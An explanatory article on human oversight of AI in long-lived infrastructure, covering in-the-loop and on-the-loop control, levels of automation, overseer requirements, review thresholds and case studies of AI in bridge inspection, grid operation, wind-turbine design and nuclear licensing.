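# Human oversight of AI in long-lived infrastructure projects: design, responsibility and records

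## What does human-in-the-loop oversight mean for infrastructure that lasts decades?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns and trains particular people, and judges their success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Developers and regulators often call this keeping a "human in the loop".

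Infrastructure makes unusual demands on human-in-the-loop oversight because it lasts so long. Engineers design bridges, power grids, railways and nuclear plants to last for decades, while the AI systems that help design, inspect and run them are replaced by newer versions every few years. An asset (a physical piece of infrastructure and the systems that run it) will therefore outlast many AI models, as well as the careers of most of the people who approve those models' proposals.

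### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

With a human in the loop, an AI proposal takes effect only after a person approves it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant of this kind for a power-grid control room. Software watches the grid for breaches of its operating limits and for unexpected events such as the loss of a line. An AI agent, originally trained to control the grid alone, suggests remedies. An action reaches the live grid only after the operator chooses and confirms it. The suggestions arrive in less than three seconds, which leaves the operator time to weigh them.

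With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) assign this kind of oversight to predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast when a part will need attention. For example, an AI system might reschedule a pump's next service without asking anyone, and a supervisor could overrule it if it had misread the pump's condition.

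Full automation leaves people out of routine decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing supply and demand on a grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. People still set the safety limits and fallback arrangements beforehand. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that when a fault occurs, the system must be able to drop to a lower level of automation at which operators can intervene in detail.

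With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval before acting, whereas with a person on the loop, it acts unless the person intervenes. Waiting is practical only where decisions are slow, so *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for separate decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory. One asset may need several arrangements at once, and methods for dividing work between person and machine have become their own field of design.

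### Where the phrase comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop, in which a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller compares it with the desired state, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures the result. The "Man in the Loop" volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967), written for NASA, describes how pilots were part of this loop in the first aircraft, which were unstable without their constant corrections, and became "systems managers" as autopilots took over that task. Engineers modelled the pilot mathematically, with a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, or observed human subjects in simulated cockpits. Smith also recorded a difficulty that remains today. A pilot could need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to the behaviour of the controls, long enough for disaster in an emergency, so anyone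 who might have to take over a loop must already be following it closely.

Later engineers had the computer run the control loop while a person supervised from outside it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) traces the idea of a human in the loop from this "supervisory control" to machine learning, where the human often labels training data or corrects a model's output. A person who marks an email as spam is in the loop in this sense. The correction improves the spam filter, but the person isn't overseeing it.

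Weapons policy used the phrase differently. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human can override, and those that need no human. It warned that the second kind, which it called human-on-the-loop weapons, can have so little supervision that they are effectively out of human control. For example, the operator of one defence system against rockets and mortars had about half a second to overrule it. Terms varied even within this field. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that a US military directive called a human-on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

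These histories have left the phrase with several meanings. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put it, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm in the aviation tradition, authorises serious actions in the weapons tradition, and supplies material for further training in the machine-learning tradition. Definitions in current use disagree as well:

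- *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant physical control, as when a driver steers a car. An engineer who approves repairs from an office would not qualify.
- Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of American and European law, count any individual who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm. Their definition covers many people whom others would place on the loop, and it covers people who have no useful effect.
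- *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of an AI system, from its requirements through design and use to governance.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) prefer not to use "human in the loop" for decision systems. They point out that a control loop returns to its starting point, whereas a decision system's output usually does not. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A reader may therefore assume that a person controls the system when that person is only kept informed, and a supplier can make a product sound safe without explaining what the person does.

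Their warning about marketing is sound, but the claim that decision systems have no loop is too broad for infrastructure. The grid assistant has one, since the operator's screen shows the new state of the grid after each action. Structural maintenance also provides feedback, but it can take years to arrive, because the effect of postponing a repair may not show until a later inspection. Someone overseeing maintenance therefore gets little of the quick correction that a pilot learns from.

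### The stages of an asset's life

People make different decisions at each stage of an asset's life, and AI can assist with all of them. The right-hand column gives example tasks.

| Stage | What people decide | A task for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether to build, and where | Forecasting traffic or electricity demand |
| Design | Form, materials and safety margins | Proposing structural layouts for given loads |
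| Approval | Whether the project may go ahead | Drafting permit applications |
| Construction | Whether the work matches the design | Comparing site photographs with the design |
| Operation | How to run the asset from hour to hour | Suggesting how to relieve an overloaded power line |
| Maintenance | What to repair, and when | Ranking defects in inspection images |
| Decommissioning | How to take the asset out of service safely | Identifying materials that need special disposal |

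Even the most heavily regulated sectors are showing interest in such tools. The programme of an AI workshop at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, included talks on an AI tool that builds permit applications and on using AI to speed up nuclear licensing. NRC slides also mention AI products for corrective action programmes, which nuclear plants use to track faults until they are resolved. For maintenance, Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms.

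The stages differ in how soon a mistake becomes apparent. An operator who accepts a poor suggestion for rerouting power may see the effect within seconds. A designer who accepts a layout with too little allowance for corrosion may never see the effect, since the weakness could take thirty years to appear. Maintenance is further complicated because the same kind of decision recurs as the asset ages. A model trained on images of young concrete may become less accurate as the concrete deteriorates. Engineers use the term "drift" for a loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions diverge from a model's training data.

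### An invented bridge

A fictional road bridge illustrates these ideas. It has a design life of 100 years, which is how long its designers intend it to serve with normal maintenance. At each inspection, drones photograph the structure. An AI model finds cracks, rust and crumbling concrete in the images and ranks the defects by urgency. An engineer works through the ranking and approves or defers each repair.

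Four terms describe who is who:

- **Provider:** the software company that develops the model and sells it under its own name.
- **Deployer:** the bridge owner, which uses the model in its own work.
- **Overseer:** the engineer, whom the owner has assigned to monitor the model and to intervene when needed.
- **Dutyholder:** a person or organisation on whom a law places a specific safety duty. For the bridge in use this is the owner. During design and construction, the law may place other duties on the designer and the building contractor.

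One organisation can hold several of these positions. An owner that built its own model would be both "provider" and "deployer", as the European Union's AI Act uses those terms. A European bridge may also depend on a provider based on another continent. The Act, in the amended text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), applies to such a provider if it places AI systems on the EU market.

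The bridge has a human in the loop because the engineer must approve every repair, but this gives her only limited control. The model's ranking of defects affects the outcome before she decides anything, because it determines which defects she examines first, and she never sees a defect that the model misses. Doing nothing is also not a safe default. A machine at rest stays at rest if its operator declines to confirm an AI's plan, but if the engineer defers a repair, the crack remains in the bridge and may grow.

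### Three jobs for one person

Rahwan gives two reasons for having a person in the loop of an AI system: the person can notice and correct misbehaviour, and someone will be accountable if the system causes harm. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including giving reasons for decisions, slowing a process down and preserving a job, and note that one person often fills several. For a long-lived asset, the most important tasks are preventing harm, carrying responsibility and leaving evidence.

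The engineer prevents harm when she notices that the model has ranked a dangerous defect too low. She may also have information that the model lacks, for instance that a road closure will soon send heavy lorries over the bridge, so that a tolerable crack is no longer tolerable. As Gaube and colleagues stress, she must be able to recognise that action is necessary and be in a position to take it. If she sees only the top twenty defects, she cannot catch a dangerous one ranked twenty-first, and if she lacks the authority to close a lane, she may have to leave it open despite a serious defect.

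Carrying responsibility means answering for the decision in court, before a professional body or to an employer. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person who lacks these may become what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed.

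Evidence lets other people find out later what happened and why. It can be a log, which the AI system writes automatically as events occur, or a decision record, which shows what the AI proposed, what a named person decided, and the reasons. The bridge's log might show that the engineer pressed "defer" on a certain morning, but only a decision record would show that she did so because the crack had not widened since the previous inspection. Organisations that adopt human approval may not plan for keeping such evidence. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026), whose own research concerns business chatbots, found that published design patterns for human-in-the-loop software generally do not specify how an organisation should record and review what its people did.

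An arrangement can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. In the best-known case, a person is responsible for harm but cannot prevent it. Crootof and colleagues cite US safety investigators, who found sixteen instances in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of a car less than one second before impact. The driver was formally in charge at the moment of the crash and could be blamed for it, but had no time to avoid it.

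Human review can also reduce harm but still leave a great deal of it. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of benefit fraud, sometimes with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found that 93 per cent of the automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins", whose presence demonstrates that someone has responded to the risks of automation, whether or not the response works. Several thousand approvals of the bridge model's rankings, each with a name and a date but no reason, would likewise show that people were involved without showing that their oversight worked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could produce such a file.

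Prevention can succeed even when record-keeping or the assignment of responsibility fails. Suppose a bridge engineer notices a loose bearing during a site visit and telephones the repair crew. The repair makes the bridge safer, but if nobody writes down what she saw, her successor won't know why it was made. Automatic balancing on a power grid may stop a chain of failures that no operator could have stopped, but no person chose that action, so any responsibility has to attach to earlier choices, such as the limits that people set for the system.

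The jobs also have to be done at different times. The engineer can prevent harm only until the crack becomes dangerous. People tend to ask who was responsible after a failure, by which time she may have retired and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The evidence has to remain readable for as long as the defect or its repair is part of the bridge, which could be the rest of its hundred-year life.

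## How is human control designed into an AI-assisted decision?

Designers first divide the work of an AI-assisted decision between people and machines. They then assign people to check the machine's part, give them the means to intervene, and decide what happens when nobody responds in time.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from research on undersea vehicles. In the 1970s, deep water was dangerous for divers, and robots could not yet work there alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator could control a remote vehicle with a computer's help. They described ten levels of automation, which later writers usually give in a shortened form:

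| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
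| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no human involvement |

Level 5 keeps a human in the loop and level 6 puts a human on the loop, though the two can look alike on a screen. Suppose the bridge software proposes deferring a repair for a year while the engineer is on holiday. At level 5 the repair stays undecided, but at level 6 the software defers it after she has had two days to object, even if no one has considered the proposal.

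A system can automate some parts of a decision and leave others to people, so a single number cannot describe how automated it is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies these functions to the invented bridge and to a protective relay, a device that triggers the disconnection of a power line when it detects a fault.

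| Function | Bridge inspection | Protective relay |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Drones photograph the bridge on a planned route | Automatic measurement of current and voltage |
| Analysing it | The AI model finds and ranks defects | Automatic comparison with preset limits |
| Choosing | The engineer approves or defers each repair | Automatic, by a fixed rule |
| Acting | A crew repairs the concrete | Automatic opening of a circuit breaker |

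The bridge inspection is highly automated in its analysis and almost entirely manual in its action. The relay system automates all four functions.

The way an analysis is set up can settle part of the decision. If bridge software shows the engineer only the defects that score above 30 out of 100, whoever set that cut-off has already chosen to defer the rest. The cut-off may be a default that nobody at the bridge owner considered. The owner can keep control of the choice by requiring a named engineer to approve the cut-off and any later change to it.

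Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An engineer who used to examine concrete now examines a ranking of photographs, which takes a different skill. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work for risks and intervene. The bridge's task layer consists of the inspection, the model, the engineer who plans repairs from the model's ranking, and the owner's budget and procedures. Its oversight layer consists of the people who look for errors in the ranking, the tools that help them, and the time and authority the owner gives them. One person can work in both layers.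 For example, the engineer uses the model when she schedules repairs from its ranking and oversees it when she corrects a rank.

Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three layers of its own. On the bridge they might look like this:

| Type of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The bridge engineer | Individual defects and their ranks | Correct a rank or order a site visit |
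| Systemic | The owner's asset manager and the provider's developers | Patterns across many inspections | Retrain the model or stop using it on certain materials |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Whether the work meets legal and contractual duties | Require retraining or suspend the model |

In every layer, overseers repeat a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the engineer notices that the model has ranked a crack 140th although it lies beside a bearing, one of the deck's supports. She judges that the crack could weaken the support, decides to override the rank, and orders a site visit. She also alerts the asset manager, because the model may have underrated cracks beside other bearings. The next round of monitoring shows whether the intervention worked.

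The cycle can break down at several points. Monitoring fails if the photographs don't show the bearing, or if the engineer overlooks the crack among hundreds of others or mistakes it for a stain. Intervention fails if she has no authority to order a site visit, or if the only suitable access platform is unavailable for a month. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a person's ability to act and the feasibility of the action. The distinction matters here because training the engineer would not make the platform available.

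Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight more narrowly. They include intervening in a system, reversing its faulty decisions and adjusting its parameters, but treat monitoring its general performance as a separate job. The broader definition is more useful for a bridge that will outlast many models, because an engineer who corrects ranks one at a time may never discover that the model underrates every crack in a certain type of concrete.

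Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them identify unclear duties and missing support. They tested whether it was practical but did not measure whether it reduced harm.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has the power to change the outcome (causal power), sufficient knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

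Without causal power, the bridge engineer can watch what the software does but cannot change the outcome. For example, she might mark a crack as urgent after the software has already sent the year's repair list to a contractor, who never sees her correction. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as another example. The owner can find these pseudo-options by testing every step from the button on the engineer's screen to the contractor's work order.

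The engineer must know enough to recognise the risk and choose a suitable response, though her knowledge does not have to be perfect. If the photographs have no scale, she cannot distinguish a hairline crack from one wide enough to let in salt water. If she does not know that the provider trained the model mainly on steel bridges, she may rely on it too much for concrete ones. Explanations of the model's output may help, and so may training in which she practises on its past errors.

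Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. An engineer who has the authority and knowledge to act may still miss a dangerous defect because her mind has wandered halfway through an afternoon of looking at photographs, nearly all of them harmless. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar problem in supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which can be too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. The employer can do more about this than the engineer can, for example by varying her work and giving her adequate rest.

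Even if she is honest, her intentions may not fit the role. If the owner judges her on staying within the repair budget, she has a reason to accept low rankings. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a recruiter who must correct unfair rankings but also invite only the candidates who seem strongest. The owner could reduce the conflict by letting her decide how serious a defect is and making another manager responsible for finding the money.

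Accountability can strengthen or weaken human control, depending on its form. An overseer who expects to explain her decisions may examine them more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the model, accepting its output becomes easier. Requiring a short reason for every important decision, whether or not she agrees with the model, removes that difference in paperwork.

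*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, adds that an overseer should be able to see that her contribution matters. It also acknowledges that interface design may not stop a person with bad intentions, although a satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that choice prevents crashes, but it suggests that a powerless overseer may also feel less responsible.

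Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because that depends on the context. Their conditions can therefore help diagnose weak oversight, but an owner who wants a minimum standard has to set one for each decision.

### Choosing the mode of oversight

The choice of mode of human control depends first on the time available, because neither approval nor a veto helps if harm would occur before a person could respond. If there is enough time, designers can weigh the delay against how severe a mistake could be and how hard it would be to reverse.

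Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes for critical infrastructure: full automation, human on the loop, human in the loop and human in command. In the "human in command" mode, people set the goals, safety limits and conditions for escalation, and the AI works only within them. The right-hand column adds examples from the bridge.

| Mode | Use proposed by Sharma and Pursiainen | A decision on the bridge |
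|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Routine operation and actions too fast for people | Setting aside duplicate photographs |
| Human on the loop | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Moving a drone flight to avoid bad weather |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network | Deferring the repair of a load-bearing beam |
| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Deciding how to use the bridge after a flood damages its foundations |

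The proposal is a sensible starting point, but the type of task alone cannot determine the mode. Deferring a beam repair counts as maintenance, so the proposal would put the human on the loop, yet a mistake could injure people and becomes harder to reverse as the beam deteriorates. The owner could let the software defer minor repairs for a week unless the engineer vetoes it, but require her approval for a year's delay or for any repair to a load-bearing part.

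One system may also need to change modes. During normal operation, a grid operator might accept an AI system's routine adjustments without reviewing each one, then require approval for every step while restoring power after a blackout. Designers have to specify what triggers the change and make the current mode obvious on the screen. Otherwise the operator may wait for the software to act without realizing that it needs her approval.

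### Actions too fast for a person

Severe consequences are normally a reason to require human approval, but some of the most severe events develop too quickly for it. A short circuit on a power line can damage equipment and disturb the rest of the grid within a fraction of a second. A protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, often in about a tenth of a second, which is too little time for an operator to read an alarm.

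People exercise control by deciding in advance how the relay will behave. Protection engineers calculate what current should trigger it and how long it should wait before acting. They coordinate the delays so that the breaker nearest the fault opens first and a more distant one opens only if the nearest one fails. A current setting that is too low could cut off customers unnecessarily, while one that is too high could leave a dangerous fault connected. After an unexpected disconnection, the engineers can examine the relay's measurements and revise the settings.

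Many relays use fixed rules and contain no AI. If an AI model proposes new settings for them, the owner can still require an engineer to approve the settings before a relay has to act on them. A relay acts in milliseconds, but its settings change over days or months, so the engineer has time to review them.

A conventional relay can also limit an AI controller. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, an international technical report that discusses placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For example, the AI might adjust the flow of power to reduce losses, while a separate relay disconnects the line at a fixed limit whatever the AI's output. This protection works only if the AI cannot change the limit and the two systems do not depend on the same faulty sensor.

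### Gates, second approvers and escalation

Slower decisions can pass through an approval gate, a point at which work stops until an authorised person decides. Adding an "approve" button does not establish who may override the AI's output or on what evidence. Suksakul and colleagues found that the usual frameworks for running machine-learning software include human reviewers and approvers, but do not systematically specify these rules either.

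A more complete rule for the bridge might read as follows. Only a qualified structural engineer may defer repair of a defect in a load-bearing part. She must have a photograph with a scale, the photograph from the previous inspection, and a forecast of heavy traffic. If she has not decided within five working days, the case goes to the chief engineer. The repair stays on the urgent list in the meantime.

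The order in which the engineer receives information also matters. After seeing a low rank, she may mainly notice the details that support it. Sterz and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The software can make her consider a case for some time before she decides, or it can withhold the AI's output until she has formed her own judgement. Both take time, and people are less willing to accept systems that force them to think first. The bridge's owner might withhold rankings only for defects in load-bearing parts and a random sample of other defects.

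Another design replaces the single recommendation with several options and the evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions, a tool of this kind for grid operators. The aim is to use the operator's expertise and to discourage relying on the AI too much or too little. A bridge engineer could similarly compare an immediate repair, a temporary weight limit and another inspection in three months, whereas with a simple gate she could only accept or reject a deferral.

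A second approver can catch errors that the first one makes, provided the two judge independently. Suppose each approver catches 80 per cent of serious defects. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96 per cent, because the second catches four-fifths of the 20 per cent that the first misses. But if the second approver sees the first one's approval and usually agrees with it, she might catch only a quarter of those misses, which lowers the total to 85 per cent.

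A second signature can make the first reviewer less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two official overseers. Giving each reviewer a separate task reduces this risk. For example, one bridge engineer could assess the defect from the photographs while another checks whether the bridge can safely carry its expected traffic until the proposed repair date.

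Escalation passes a case to someone with more authority or different knowledge. The bridge engineer might refer an unusual crack to a concrete specialist, and a request to close the bridge to a senior manager. A run of similar errors should go to the people who maintain the model, because correcting individual ranks won't remove the cause. Each route needs a deadline and a protective action to take by default if nobody responds in time. For example, the engineer could have standing authority to close one lane if nobody answers an urgent request within an hour.

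### Stopping safely and falling back

Stopping the AI and stopping the asset are separate actions. The owner can switch off the defect-ranking model in seconds, but the bridge will still carry traffic. Closing the bridge protects its users but diverts vehicles onto other roads and may delay ambulances. The safe state may therefore be a weight limit or a closed lane rather than a full closure.

Other assets need different safe states. A train can usually stop at a signal, but a burning train in a tunnel may be safer if it continues to the exit. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so operators must keep cooling it. A power company cannot make a grid safe by switching everything off, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it. For each asset, designers have to identify a safe state that operators can reach and maintain, even during the failure that made them want to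 stop.

In manual fallback, people take over the AI's work, for which they need time, current information and practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes a proposal for power grids in which the AI sends an alarm in advance when its confidence is low, so that the operator can prepare. Such an alarm is useful only if low confidence precedes most errors, because it gives no warning when the model makes an error with high confidence.

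Transferring control can cause trouble. In the 1970s, engineers who built computer-assisted undersea arms found that the operator's control and the remote arm could be in different positions when the operator took over, and the operator had to remove the mismatch before continuing. A bridge engineer could face a similar mismatch if the model's repair list is out of date when she takes over, perhaps because it still shows completed jobs as open.

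Falling back to manual review also requires enough people. If an inspection produces 6,000 photographs and an engineer needs one minute for each, the first review would take 100 hours without the model. An owner who has allowed only 20 hours needs extra reviewers or a fixed list of parts to examine first. The list should come from the structure's design, since the model's old rankings may reflect the fault that led the owner to switch it off.

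### Deciding which cases a person should review

The bridge engineer approves or defers every repair that the software proposes, but the model also dismisses many marks as harmless stains or scratches. Reviewing every dismissal would take a great deal of her time, so a referral rule selects the ones worth reviewing.

Let p be the chance that a dismissed mark is really a serious defect, d the chance that the engineer catches such a defect if she reviews it, M the cost of missing it, and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × M. With a review, the owner pays R and still bears the loss from defects that the engineer misses, for a total of R + p × (1 − d) × M. Review is cheaper when

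p × d × M > R.

The left-hand side is the loss the owner can expect the review to prevent. Dividing both sides by d × M shows that a case warrants review if p is greater than the threshold R ÷ (d × M).

Suppose that R is £50, M is £20,000 and d is 0.8. The £50 includes the engineer's time, the supporting software and the delay to other work. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 16,000, or about 0.31 per cent, so the engineer should review a mark if it has more than about one chance in 320 of being a serious defect. If overload reduces d to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. A mark with a 0.4 per cent chance of being serious would then no longer qualify for review, because the expected saving would fall from £64 to £40, which is less than the £50 cost of the review.

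The calculation for a single case does not account for the time needed to review all the cases. If 800 dismissed marks a month exceed the threshold and each takes six minutes to review, the engineer needs 80 hours, about half a full-time month. If she has only 40 hours, she must review each mark in three minutes or leave half of them unseen. Experiments are needed to determine how much reviewers' accuracy falls under such conditions, and an owner should measure d rather than assume it.

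Raising the threshold reduces the engineer's workload, but hiring another reviewer could also relieve the overload. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 800 marks, or eight, are serious defects. The engineer would catch 6.4 of them on average with d at 0.8, and four with d at 0.5. At £20,000 per defect, the difference is worth £48,000 a month. If another reviewer could restore the original accuracy for less than that, hiring one would be better than referring fewer cases.

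The rule also leaves out the harm a mistaken reviewer can do. If the engineer wrongly orders a site visit for 2 per cent of harmless marks, and each visit costs £2,500, false alarms add about £50 to the expected cost of a review and double the threshold to about 0.62 per cent. The possibility of a rare disaster lowers the threshold. If missing a defect could cost £20 million, the original threshold of 0.31 per cent falls to about one in 320,000, and even that figure depends on putting a price on deaths and injuries. An owner may reasonably decide, or the law may require, that an engineer review every mark on certain parts regardless of the calculation.

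The decision depends on a realistic value for p, and a model's confidence score is not automatically a probability. About one in a hundred of the marks that the model scores at 1 per cent should turn out to be serious, and the owner has to check this against later inspections. Errors can also share a cause. If wet concrete makes the model less accurate, hundreds of marks photographed on a rainy day may all have misleading scores.

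Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction as an alternative to relying on a single score. For each case, the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the system proceeds automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On the bridge, a set containing only "stain" would need no review, while one containing "stain" and "corrosion crack" would go to the engineer. In some tasks, people who chose from such sets made more accurate decisions. But the probability is an average over many cases, so it does not guarantee the same accuracy for every type of defect. It may also no longer hold when new photographs differ from those the developers used to calibrate the system.

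Neither method can refer a defect that the model has not marked. The owner can have the engineer look for these in a random sample of the photographs that would otherwise go unseen, but the sample has to be large. If she examines 200 and finds no serious defect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, almost five times the referral threshold. She would need about 960 clean photographs to show that the rate was below 0.31 per cent, even if she never missed a defect. Examining them at six minutes each would take 96 hours.

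## How do people oversee AI in infrastructure today, from design to operation?

Organisations have begun to test human oversight of AI at several stages of an asset's life, though few of the trials involve live infrastructure. Researchers in China had an AI system design the foundation of a floating wind turbine and submitted the result to an outside certifier. A team from two US national laboratories had AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps) act out part of a nuclear licensing review. Dutch grid operators, by contrast, use a planning tool in their daily work in the control room.

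### Design: the foundation of a floating wind turbine

A floating wind turbine stands on a steel platform moored to the seabed. The platform must withstand storms, resist fatigue from years of waves and be cheap enough to build. Engineers usually transfer each draft by hand between programs, such as from the one that draws the shape to the one that calculates the stresses, and start again when a check fails. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle with a system called The AI Engineer and used it to design a platform for a 20-megawatt turbine.

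A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, directs the work by choosing which program to run next. It leaves the physics to deterministic solvers, engineering programs that always give the same answer to the same input. The work has four phases:

1. The language model turns written requirements, including the sea conditions and the certifier's rules, into a structured specification.
2. Solvers develop the design. One removes steel where stress is low and restores it where stress is high. Others enlarge the resulting shape to suit the turbine, adjust its dimensions and simulate its behaviour in wind and waves.
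3. The system produces drawings and a design report.
4. A scoring module called the Automated Reviewer determines whether the search can stop.

The solvers provide the main safety checks. One of these, the unity check, divides the load on a part by the load the rules allow. A result of 1.05 means the part is overloaded by 5 per cent, so the system has to change the design and calculate again. The language model cannot alter that result, however plausible its text is.

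The Automated Reviewer gives each design a score out of 100 for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search ends when the weighted total reaches 85 and no single score is below 60. Steel use and cost make up 55 per cent of the total, so the score largely measures economy, and safety depends mostly on the solver checks that come before it.

Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt design that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The AI system's platform needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1 per cent less than TuQiang's 278, or about 450 tonnes less for the whole platform. Its estimated cost was also 8.1 per cent lower. In simulations, its strength, fatigue life and mooring loads stayed within the limits.

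The team then submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the basic design and stability, then about strength and fatigue life, and finally about moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. After some refinements, the design received Approval in Principle, which certifies that a concept meets the relevant rules and can proceed to detailed design.

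The AI Engineer leaves much of the engineering still to be done. It does not produce weld maps, weld inspection schedules or plans for lifting the platform in the shipyard. It also cannot run the wave-tank tests that engineers need to study breaking waves. The 8.1 per cent saving could shrink if detailed design adds steel.

Yu and colleagues also overstate what the certificate shows. They treat it as proof that the Automated Reviewer's threshold predicts professional judgement, but they submitted only their best design, which had scored 91. Nobody knows whether a design scoring 86 would pass or one scoring 80 would fail. With one success in one attempt, the true pass rate could be as low as 5 per cent and still fall within the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

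Better evidence comes from 11 existing floating wind projects, which the team scored both with the Automated Reviewer and against published certification rules. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same ranking. But people designed those projects, and an automated search may find unusual designs that score well because the scoring formula omits something important.

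Engineers can inspect the work at the end of each phase, change the priorities or fix part of the design in place. The system can also run to the end without these interventions. Yu and colleagues argue that the engineer who submits the design should remain ultimately accountable for it. They expect engineers to spend less time running calculations and more time choosing the solvers, standards and objectives.

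The choice of objectives would matter a great deal for a bridge with a 100-year life. If the designers rewarded low cost and gave no weight to ease of inspection, the search could produce a light, cheap bridge with joints that inspectors cannot reach. The AI Engineer considers ease of inspection in a secondary evaluation, but the score that ends the search does not include it. The study also did not test whether an engineer who receives the finished drawings and report could find a serious mistake in them, as her accountability would require.

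### Approval: licensing questions between AI agents

Before anyone can build a new type of nuclear reactor in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the design and sends the applicant formal requests for more information. Each round typically takes 60 to 90 days. The review of NuScale's design generated more than 4,000 questions, and the company spent over $500 million on its application. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents working for the regulator and the applicant exchange routine questions directly.

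Each side's agents can search that side's private documents but not the other's. Every message between the two sides passes through a shared host, which keeps a permanent copy. The system distinguishes a simple question from a formal request, because a formal request has legal consequences and starts a deadline for the applicant.

The researchers tried the system on an imaginary application to use fault-detection software on equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a reactor coolant. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked for the software's settings and then for its expected detection times. The applicant's agent answered both questions, and the exchange ended in under two minutes. In another, the answers showed that the software's test reports were incomplete and lacked an independent quality review. The regulator's agent drafted a formal request, and the process stopped until a human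 reviewer confirmed the request.

The 60 days include drafting, management review and preparing a real applicant's answer, whereas the agents in the rehearsal already had the documents they needed. The two times therefore do not show a reduction from 60 days to two minutes.

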